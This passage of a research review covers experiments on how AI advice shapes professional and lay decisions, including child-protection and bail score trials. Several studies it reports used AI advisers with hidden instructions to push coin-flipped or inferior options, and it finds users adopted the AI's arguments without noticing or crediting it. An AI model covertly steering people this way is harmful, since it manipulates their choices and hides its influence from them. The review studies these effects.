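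The specialists with less industry experience did worse without the AI and gained more from it. In the old baseball experiment, knowledgeable people also benefited less from a good rule. Men gained nearly four times as much from the AI as women, although the two did equally well without it. But in the hospital records that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues examined, female radiologists were 6 percentage points less likely than male ones to override the AI, so the difference in gains doesn't show that women are generally less receptive to AI.

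### Physicians who could see that the AI was wrong

The radiologists and loan specialists never learned whether they had been right. Feedback might let professionals discover how good an AI is. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an unusually direct chance to do so. The 223 participants in their two experiments were recruited online and said they worked as doctors.

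Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, since recovery rates were the same in both groups. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In the second, 70 percent recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect.

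At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Drug worked: "highly sensitive" | Drug worked: "less sensitive" | Drug useless: "highly sensitive" | Drug useless: "less sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
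| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians had good reason to follow the labels at first, but they still believed them after 60 patients. One likely explanation is that the labels affected which results the physicians saw. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to an average of about 27 "highly sensitive" patients, of whom about 19 would have recovered, and to about 17 "less sensitive" ones, of whom about 12 would have recovered. The recovery rates are the same, but anyone who goes by the number of successes will think the drug works better in the first group. The physicians also left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little to compare the successes in that group with.

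That excuse is weaker in the second experiment. The physicians left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and saw most of them recover, but still rated the useless drug at 47.

Lay people had made the same mistakes in an earlier study by the same researchers, so medical training offered no obvious protection. However, because the disease was invented, the physicians could not use most of what they knew. A doctor who understood how a drug worked might have questioned the labels sooner. Vinas and colleagues also note that most doctors learn to follow tested classifications unless they have strong reasons not to, and that the participants probably assumed this one had been validated.

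The experiments do not show that a label from an AI is more persuasive than one from another source. Labels misled people in the same way in the earlier study, which did not describe them as coming from an AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians with more favourable attitudes to AI did not follow the labels significantly more than others. Pearson and colleagues did find that pattern among lay people asked to identify fake faces.

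### Whose cases get the benefit of a score

Public officials might follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about a person's ethnicity or class, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call "selective adherence" in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They asked people in the Netherlands to make decisions about teachers, given predictions of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. But they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

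When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, they found no selective adherence. This is one of the clearer differences between professionals and lay people, but its cause is uncertain. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the difference might fade as officials forget the scandal.

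*‘Just like I thought’* found another kind of selectivity among Dutch police officers, who trusted and followed a mock predictive policing system when its recommendations matched their professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Trusting advice more when it agrees with one's own evidence is reasonable, because two sources that agree are more likely to be right. But officers who accept advice only when they already agree with it would reject a fair system's corrections as well as a faulty system's errors, so the advice could not correct their mistakes.

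In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (2020), Skeem, Scurich and Monahan gave 340 judges a hypothetical case, varying whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent and whether the file included a risk assessment. The assessment made the judges less likely to imprison the affluent defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one.

Both defendants had the same risk information, so the difference arose in how the judges used the score, and checking the score for bias would not have revealed it. Among Green and Chen's lay participants, scores also widened a gap between groups of defendants. Judicial experience therefore does not seem to guarantee that a score affects all defendants equally. However, a written case leaves out the hearing and the lawyers' arguments, which might make class more or less prominent.

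### When the AI offers something other than an answer

All these experiments gave professionals a prediction or a label to accept or reject. The sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues examined what else an AI might usefully show them. Doctors can give a sepsis patient fluids to raise blood pressure, drugs that tighten blood vessels, or, later, drugs that remove excess fluid. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, the drugs that tighten blood vessels can disturb the heart's rhythm, and heart or kidney disease can limit all these options. Guidelines cannot determine the best plan for every patient.

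The researchers first observed and interviewed six intensive care teams. They then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while deciding on difficult cases using several experimental screens. The screens showed recommended plans, unusual features of the case and what other doctors had done.

Some kinds of information helped the physicians resolve contradictions in the evidence, some led them to consider alternatives, and some led them to prefer a particular plan. Information could therefore be useful even if it didn't indicate what to do. Accurate information could also be useless, for example if the physicians already knew it. They found information most valuable when it added to what they knew and concerned the part of the decision they were working on.

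This fits Moehring's suggestion that an AI should concentrate on information that people are not already using. It may also explain why accurate predictions can disappoint experts, since AI tends to be most accurate in straightforward cases, where experts need the least help. But asking physicians to think aloud shows only how a screen changed their plans, and these patients' cases were so difficult that nobody could say with confidence whether the new plans were better.

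## Experiments with language models and agents

A language model can generate arguments for its answer, and an agent can also make some of the choices that lead to the answer. For example, an agent analysing data may select how to measure the outcome and which records to include. A careful user can catch outright mistakes, but a choice between two reasonable methods is harder to notice because neither looks wrong.

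### An agent with a randomly chosen preference

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in a randomised trial, published in October 2026 as *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* In the trial, 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had, worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8.

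The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes the task in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). A fictional farming cooperative offered its members an advisory service, and about 40 percent had joined. The board would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent, and otherwise end it. The board had not defined productivity, so the participants had to define it and make three other decisions.

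| Choice | Options | Took the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Equal, or in proportion to production | 90% |
| Method | Compare changes over time, or compare farms directly and adjust for their differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | Those that joined, or all members | 81% |

A virtual coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each participant and each choice. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, without inventing data or hiding unfavourable results, and allowed it to change its position if the evidence clearly supported the other option.

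Participants took the agent's side on 86 percent of the choices. Without any influence the figure would have been 50 percent, because the coin was equally likely to favour either option. The researchers estimated the agent's effect at 72 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 60 to 83. If the agent determined 72 percent of the choices and participants decided the other 28 percent themselves, half of those 28 would match the agent by chance, adding 14 to the 72 for a total of 86 percent.

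Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, reports that the agent stated its preference first on 77 percent of the choices. On 39 percent, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In the 38 cases where the participant stated a preference first, participants switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed and 6 percent of the time when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan, then accepted the agent's objections to two parts of it.

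The participants did not necessarily choose badly, since both options were defensible and an analyst with no strong view may reasonably accept a good argument. Guo and colleagues' measures of reliance require a right answer, so they don't work here. However, participants mostly heard one side, since the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. A board that had paid for an expert's independent judgement would largely have received the results of coin flips.

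The 86 percent figure comes from one task with artificial data and an agent instructed to take sides. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming. Another model might present both options without being told to.

### The reasons people gave afterwards

After the task, participants explained each choice without access to the conversation, and 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They recalled most of their choices correctly, so poor memory does not explain this. Participants who had followed the agent every time were about as confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100) as those who had departed from it at least once (73).

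The 15 percent figure does not prove that the others were unaware of the agent's influence. The survey asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and someone persuaded by an argument can answer truthfully by repeating it. But the board could not have learned from their written reasons how much the agent had contributed. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully reveal its influence.

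### From the choices to the recommendation

A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent favoured extending the service or ending it. When the agent favoured extension, 54 percent of participants recommended extension, compared with 36 percent when it favoured ending the service. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated the effect at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The trial therefore doesn't establish whether the agent's opinion on the final question influenced participants by itself.

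By that stage the agent had already influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the four earlier choices. Each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. The 17 points don't include this indirect influence. Among participants who recommended either extending or ending the service, the agent's preferences on the four choices correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. The 82 percent comes from an exploratory analysis of at most 50 recommendations, so it is less certain than the result for the four choices themselves.

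The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun, so early results could in principle have shaped it. This matters most for borderline findings. Late registration is unlikely to have produced a 72-point effect of a coin flip.

### Fewer serious errors

Another 11 recruits chose to work without the agent. Reviewers who did not know which analyses had involved the agent found serious errors in 6 of their 11 analyses, compared with 3 of the 50 done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

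This comparison was not randomised, so people who declined an agent may differ in skill or motivation from those who accepted one. Because only 11 people declined, their true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 83 percent. Still, the difference is large and consistent with the rest of the trial. An agent can prevent coding mistakes and also settle choices that have no wrong answer.

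IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change the agent's influence, although a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference. Expertise seemed to help in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), where 20 professionals used an agent on a data-science test that a large American company had used in hiring. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted slower progress so they could break the task into parts and check the agent's work. Expertise may help people recognise wrong answers but not help them resist a reasonable argument.

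### The preferences agents already have

Agents have preferences in ordinary use too, although nobody assigns those preferences at random. When the agent in the trial was not told to favour anything, it made the same five choices in 91 percent of runs.

A shared agent could therefore make analysts much more consistent with each other. If analysts working alone split evenly on each of the four choices, two of them would agree on all four about 6 percent of the time. If both followed an agent with fixed preferences 86 percent of the time, that figure would rise to about 33 percent. Their agreement would not be evidence that they were right, because it would come from the shared agent.

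An agent's choices can also depend on how the question is framed. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), the model GLM-5.2 analysed the link between an exposure and a disease. How often it reached a given conclusion differed by 88 percentage points between a framing that fitted prior beliefs about the exposure and one that went against them. One choice left to the agent was whether to adjust for things that happened after the exposure, such as medication use. Adjusting for these can hide some of the exposure's effect. The gap fell to 72 points when the user asked for the total effect, and to 54 when the user also pointed out which measures came after the exposure. Users who know which analysis they want can therefore limit the agent's discretion, but those who most need an agent's help may not know which analysis to ask for.

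A user's openly stated belief had much less effect in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026). Two agents produced almost the same estimates after being prompted with an anti-immigration view as they had before, whereas human researchers' own attitudes to immigration had shifted their estimates in the expected direction. Agents may resist a user's stated opinion more than they resist expectations about the subject itself, but this comparison is tentative because the two papers used different tasks.

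### Advisers that promote a worse option

An adviser can also favour a plainly worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a trial that Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues published in September 2026. The 233 participants made everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. Participants rated the options before and after consulting an AI adviser.

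Some AI advisers had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option. They raised the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight times, a shift of up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Yet in the financial decisions, 87 percent of participants called one version of the misleading adviser helpful, compared with 79 percent for a version that also used established influence tactics and 97.5 percent for a neutral adviser. Satisfaction ratings would therefore be a poor way to detect such advice.

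### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Advice can also change whether people answer at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian animation, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could see answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, and those answers were almost always wrong.

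The researchers chose such questions because, if advice is usually right, a person who stops saying "I don't know" may simply have learned the answer.

Access to the AI cut the share of "don't know" responses from 36 to 6 percent in the first experiment and from 44 to 3 percent in the second. The other three experiments also tested incentives. Some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

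| Experiment | "Don't know", no AI | "Don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second study, no incentive | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Second study, incentive | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Third study, no incentive | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Third study, incentive | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fourth study, no incentive | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fourth study, incentive | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

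People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. The advice must therefore have led them to give wrong answers to some questions they would have got right on their own, as well as to answer questions they would have left blank.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people set a lower threshold for answering when they see a fluent answer. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that people answered more often because they were more confident of being right. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50 percent. Participants with incentives reported an average confidence of 38 out of 100 without the AI and 74 with it. An increase that large would lead people to answer more often even if their threshold had not changed. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare people who are equally confident.

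In the third study, the incentives led people to consult the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, to decline more often and to get more answers right. But people with the AI still did much worse than people without it, losing about 6 cents per question on average, compared with half a cent.

Since nearly all the advice was wrong, anything that made people rely more on their own judgement was likely to help. In the experiments by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, the rule was good, but people who stood to earn money followed it less and did worse. Incentives may make people less willing to take advice without making them better at judging it. An experiment needs both right and wrong advice to distinguish these two effects.

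An experiment in which the AI is always wrong also cannot show whether AI makes people less accurate in ordinary use. In the third study, people were right 28 percent of the time alone and 11 percent of the time with wrong advice. If they were right 90 percent of the time when the AI was right, an AI that was right on 22 percent of the questions would bring them back to 28 percent. When the researchers put their questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest but often answered the others correctly, so the drop in accuracy does not carry over to better models. It is untested whether "I don't know" answers would decline as much with a mostly reliable AI.

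### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used both right and wrong advice. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slower deliberation (System 2), and Shaw and Nave add AI as a "System 3" outside the brain. They define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation.

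Their three experiments, with 1,372 people, adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The researchers secretly controlled whether the AI assistant was right. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong. At those rates, an AI that is right more than 37.5 percent of the time improves accuracy overall.

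People who used the AI also became more confident, even when it was wrong, and neither time pressure nor incentives removed the pattern. The pattern does not by itself show that people barely scrutinised the AI's answers, because people who sensibly trust a usually reliable tool would also do worse when it fails. But that explanation is weaker here than for film trivia, since anyone can check the puzzle's answer in a few seconds. Wharton Executive Education (2026) goes further, summarising the theory as saying that System 3 influences today's decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but experiments with short puzzles cannot establish this.

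### A language model meant to reduce bias

The reasons a language model gives can also correct people's mistakes. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organisation, tested this with 3,793 British and American adults in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). One group had no AI, a second could choose to consult Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. A fourth group also had to message the model, but for this group BIT instructed it to encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

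One scenario tested the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people stick with a choice because they have already paid for it. Participants had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned of a better, free room at a library. Without AI, those who had paid $300 were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel room than those who had paid $30. In the group that had to consult the ordinary AI, the gap was 16 points.

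Another scenario tested outcome bias. A taxi driver chose the route that made drivers late less often, and participants then chose a route for the next trip. Bad luck on the first trip made participants without AI 32 percentage points more likely to switch to the worse route, compared with 10 points in the same AI group. The AI also nearly eliminated the effect of a random number on people's estimates of how many babies are born in America each day, though it may have done this by giving them the answer.

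The ordinary AI made a different bias worse. Some people choosing a magazine subscription saw a "decoy", a print-only subscription at the same price as one for print and online access together. The decoy is supposed to make the combined offer look attractive. It had this effect on people who had to use the ordinary AI, but not on people without AI. In BIT's own tests with the decoy present, the model could identify the trick and still recommend the combined offer as the logical choice, which may explain the result.

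Requiring people to consult the AI also made more of them drop out. Only 70 percent of those who had to use the ordinary version finished, compared with 94 percent of those without AI. The people who left differed from those who stayed, so some of the apparent improvement may reflect who remained. When BIT took the AI away and posed similar sunk-cost and decoy problems, it found no significant differences between the groups, so there was no sign that people had learned to avoid the biases themselves.

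### Physicians and written cases

In October 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues published *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial with 50 American physicians. All worked through written patient cases with their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored their reasoning as well as their final diagnoses. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. Like the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, these physicians gained little from access to a capable AI system.

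Trials published in 2025 had better results. Goh and colleagues asked 92 physicians to make decisions about managing patients' care, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues had the clinician and the AI assess each case separately. The AI then described where the two assessments agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when the clinician did, compared with 75 percent for clinicians using ordinary resources. Both arrangements improved clinicians' accuracy, but the AI alone was more accurate still, at 90 percent.

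Such gains depend on correct advice. Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, advice from ChatGPT-4o on six cases. For some of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These physicians averaged 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those whose advice contained no planted errors.

These trials used GPT-4-generation models, so they probably understate how often a current model would be right. They are better evidence that physicians can miss an AI's mistakes, although physicians might respond differently to a model that rarely makes any. The written cases also came with the relevant facts already selected, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to find out which facts matter.

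## Randomised trials in child protection and the courts

In experiments with written cases, participants' decisions don't affect a real child or defendant. Some researchers have instead given public officials risk scores for a random share of their real cases. Three of these trials were in child protection and one was in a county court that sets bail.

### Three trials with similar scores

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in the large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, with 4,681 children. They assigned whole households at random, so a family reported again stayed in the same group. Teams opened the same screen for every family, but it showed no score for about half of them.

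*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a 14-month trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors received a predictive risk score alongside the usual case records and decided which cases needed closer scrutiny.

The third trial, in Douglas County, Colorado, began in February 2019 and was to run for a year, according to *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a page by the tool's developers at the Centre for Social Data Analytics. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman published the results in 2025 as *Algorithms and Decision-Making*. They also worked with Eiermann on the study of meeting transcripts from the same county.

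| | Large Colorado county | Northampton County | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | Teams deciding whether to investigate | Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny | Teams deciding whether to investigate |
| When they saw it | After hearing the allegation, before deliberating | Alongside the case records | After a first discussion and assessment |
| Effect on decisions | As many investigations, but of different children | More services and foster placements at the highest predicted risk, little change elsewhere | Slightly more investigations of high-risk reports |
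| Effect on children | 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injury | Fewer later reports of maltreatment | Too few data to detect one |

The trials measured different things, so their effects cannot be put on a common scale. In *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate*, the local outlet LehighValleyNews.com describes the county's tool as predicting whether a child will enter out-of-home care within a year. If a high score leads supervisors to place more children in care, the score helps cause the outcome it predicts, so the extra placements found in Northampton are not evidence that the score was right. The fall in later reports is better evidence, but some of it could be because children in foster care no longer live in the home that people were reporting.

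### Fewer injuries, with wide margins

Grimon and Mills evaluated the score using statewide hospital records. With the score, injury admissions fell from about 17 to 13 per 100 children (p = 0.068). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 40 percent to a rise of about 2 percent.

They also combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the agency removed from home during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations worse on the index than other children. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them.

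Much of the benefit seems to have gone to very few children. The share of children in the worst 1 percent of the index fell from 1.5 to 0.6 percent, a difference of about 20 children. If each of those 20 would otherwise have been six standard deviations worse off, they would account for the whole average change. A benefit there is plausible, since more than half of the children with maltreatment confirmed by a hospital were in that worst 1 percent. But a handful of children could therefore have changed the result noticeably.

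For 11 percent of the children who were supposed to have a score, the team tried to open it but could not because the tool was temporarily unavailable. Those children did no better than the children in the group without scores, which supports the finding.

### Investigating different children

Teams that could see the score did not investigate more of the high-scoring families, which would have been the most obvious way for it to help. At every score, the chance of an investigation was almost the same whether or not the team could see the score. An earlier draft of the paper reported that showing the score slightly weakened the link between high scores and investigations, but that result disappeared when Grimon and Mills left out 544 children whose reports had gone to an overflow group that did not use the tool.

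Teams that saw scores chose different children to investigate within each range of scores. Among children the agency decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower if the team had seen a score. The agency visited none of these families in either group, so its visits cannot explain the difference, and the teams must have become better at recognising children who were safe. Investigators, who did not normally see the score, found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited in the group with scores, compared with 6 percent in the group without.

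A score can help a team without deciding the case. Suppose a family has a score of 18 and a teacher reports that the child keeps arriving late. The team can see at once from the score that the family has a long history, and can spend its time on what is new. At that same score, another visit may achieve little if an investigator visited last month and nothing has changed, but it may achieve a lot if a violent former partner has just moved back in.

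The teams' notes offer some evidence that this happened. Grimon and Mills used a language-processing model to sort the notes into 131 topics, then tested whether the topics revealed which teams had seen a score. They did, but only slightly better than chance. The researchers also counted words in two groups they thought the score might affect:

- **Family structure:** words such as "sibling" and "custody" appeared in 4.1 percentage points more of the discussions (p = 0.059).
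- **Time:** words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" appeared in 4.3 points more (p = 0.039).

The model did not use the current allegation, so attention to what had changed would add information that the score lacked. The INSEAD working paper found the reverse among radiologists, who made less use of the patient's history. The Colorado evidence is weaker because word counts are a rough measure and the notes contain only what someone typed.

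The benefit was also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes contained "unclear" or a question mark, or where the team talked for at least 15 minutes. That fits the idea that the score saved work on the family's history and left more time for the hard parts of the case. But difficult cases also involved more harm to begin with, so any improvement could prevent more of it.

Scores may also have corrected a racial bias. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than the rate for other children, while teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the Northampton score widened racial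 gaps.

### Would the score have done better alone?

No agency could legally have let the score decide which children to investigate, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if one had. They took the children whose teams had not seen scores, ranked them by score, and supposed that the agency investigated the top 30 percent. Where this matched the team's decision, they used the child's real outcome. Where the team had investigated a child outside the top 30 percent, they assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm, which favours the score. Where the team had not investigated a child in the top 30 percent, they tried a range of possible benefits from investigating.

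Teams with the score did better than this best case for the score alone, unless a visit had an implausibly large benefit. The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial is consistent with synergy but does not establish it. The paper's claim that people and algorithm together "outperform" automation is stronger than its evidence on harm supports.

The estimates of who would be investigated are more reliable because they don't depend on assumptions about what a visit achieves. Using the score alone would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than the teams did, with no sign that this would have prevented more harm.

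A milder option is to require an investigation above a cutoff, as the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has done. Among children with the highest score whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams worked without the tool. A mandatory rule might have protected some of these children. When teams had the tool, the figure was about 0.1, so they had already achieved most of the possible gain using their own judgement.

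Northampton County has also used a cutoff for low scores to save work. When officials demonstrated the tool to the county council, supervisors were using it to check reports that a screener had rejected. If the score was between 1 and 8, the supervisor could drop the matter without reading the file. Athey and colleagues model this danger, in which a good AI leads people to gather less evidence. A low score might only mean that the family has no history, and in that case a screener's mistake about a serious new allegation would probably go uncorrected.

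### What workers said in Douglas County

The tool in the Douglas County trial had a smaller effect on decisions, and the transcripts that Eiermann and colleagues analysed help to explain why. They come from 41 meetings soon after the county introduced the tool. Some teams could see a score and others could not. Teams took about 12 minutes on average to review a report.

When the score matched what the team had already decided, workers noted the agreement and moved on, and nobody in the transcripts questioned the score. The Dutch police officers reacted to their system in much the same way.

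Workers paid little attention to middling scores. One team could not decide whether a complicated report justified an investigation, opened the score, and found that it was 8, near the middle of the scale. A worker said that this was "probably about how we're feeling". Another worker called middling scores "useless". The team most needed help with cases like these, but a middling score did not favour either investigating or not investigating.

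The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, from under 5 percent for scores below 9 to 35 percent for a score of 20. Workers could have chosen a percentage above which they would investigate, but they discussed only the 1–20 score. Grimon and Mills found the same in their county. The chance of removal is easier to weigh against the burden of a visit than a rank is, so workers in both places seem not to have used the more useful number.

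When a score conflicted with the team's view, workers usually explained the conflict away. They gave three kinds of reason:

- **Too much history:** the model could not take account of a recent event such as a divorce, and it could go on counting problems that the agency had already investigated.
- **Too much weight on one fact:** workers thought that a parent's drinking raised the score even when nothing suggested that it endangered the child.
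- **Missing context:** the model did not know, for example, that a parent was already seeing a counsellor, or that the caller was a parent in a custody dispute.

Most of these objections were reasonable, because the model did not have the current report. But workers wrongly assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score. The Douglas County model did not use those records. Someone who believes it did will think a high score partly repeats the court records they have just read, although the score is separate evidence. This mistake is the opposite of correlation neglect, and it leads people to give the score too little weight.

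Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had decided against investigating an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, which involved alleged sexual abuse, the team had planned to take no action because another report about the child was already open. A score of 20 made a worker uncomfortable with that plan, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the other report. In both cases, workers already knew about the gap and looked at it again because of the score.

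A more typical worker was surprised by a score but added, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think." Across the reports, the score was unrelated to the decision to investigate. Eiermann and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the scores rarely led anyone to reconsider. This is weak evidence, because Grimon and Mills found the same lack of relationship in a trial where the score seems to have helped. The conversations are better evidence, but the study did not follow what happened to the children, so it cannot show whether the workers were right to stand by their decisions.

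### Why the three trials differ

The results may differ less than they appear to. Grimon and Mills say that the Douglas County trial was too small to detect effects on children, partly because of the pandemic and partly because of its design. The trial randomised teams rather than families, so a family reported twice could have a score the first time and none the second. Most reports concern previously reported families, so this mixing would blur any lasting difference between the groups. The trial could have missed a benefit as large as the one in the other Colorado county.

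The choice of outcome also matters, because the number of maltreatment reports depends on who is watching a child as well as on how the child is treated. Baron and colleagues found fewer later reports. Grimon and Mills found only 5 percent fewer, which could easily be chance, and they would have reported no clear benefit if they had relied on that measure. Later reports from the police fell by 12.5 percent and those from people such as teachers rose by about 8 percent, though neither change was statistically significant.

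Differences in the quality of the tools are a less convincing explanation. The same research centre built both Colorado tools, using similar kinds of regression to predict removal from home within two years. At the highest score, the risk of removal was 48 percent in the larger county and 35 percent in Douglas County. Northampton officials put the risk in their top category at about 38 percent over one year. These differences are too small to make one tool obviously useful and another useless.

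A difference in timing fits the evidence better. In Douglas County, teams opened the score after they had discussed the report and reached a first view, so it could only confirm or challenge that view. In the larger county, teams opened it after hearing the allegation and before deliberating, so it could affect what they discussed, and Grimon and Mills found a change there. Laboratory experiments only partly support this explanation, because delaying advice mostly changed which mistakes people made. However, participants in those experiments worked alone, judging photographs, so there was no discussion that the advice could redirect.

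The score may have had a more direct effect in Northampton because the prediction was more relevant to the decision. Predicting placement in care is directly relevant to whether a child needs services or a placement, but only loosely relevant to whether a new allegation meets the legal standard for an investigation, which the Colorado teams had to decide.

Inexperience may also explain the difference between the counties, since the Douglas County workers were new to their tool and some admitted that they had not read the training materials. But if practice were essential, the benefit in the larger county should have grown during the trial. Instead, it was about the same for children reported in each of the first three quarters of the trial and disappeared for those reported in the last quarter, probably because they had little time to appear in hospital records.

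The counties differed in all these ways at once, so comparing them does not isolate a cause. A trial that randomly varied when teams saw the score would directly test the timing explanation.

### Bail decisions in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, people who have been arrested soon appear before a judge, who decides the terms of their release. The judge can accept a signature bond, which requires no payment, or set cash bail, which the person must deposit to go free. From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, the court provided a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in a random half of these hearings.

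The tool is a simple point score, which many people would not call AI. It uses the person's age, criminal history and current charge to score the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and to produce a warning flag for violence. A fixed formula converts these into a recommendation.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,891 first arrests from the trial to test whether the recommendation made the judge more accurate. It counts two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again, and requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again even without it.

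### Judging decisions when half the outcomes are missing

The second kind of mistake cannot be observed. If the judge sets cash bail, nobody finds out what the person would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decisions under study also determine which outcomes become known. Dawes's admissions officers had the same problem, as do banks, which never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

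Comparing the known outcomes directly would be misleading, because a judge who released only the safest tenth of defendants would see very few new arrests but would have set bail for many defendants who didn't need it.

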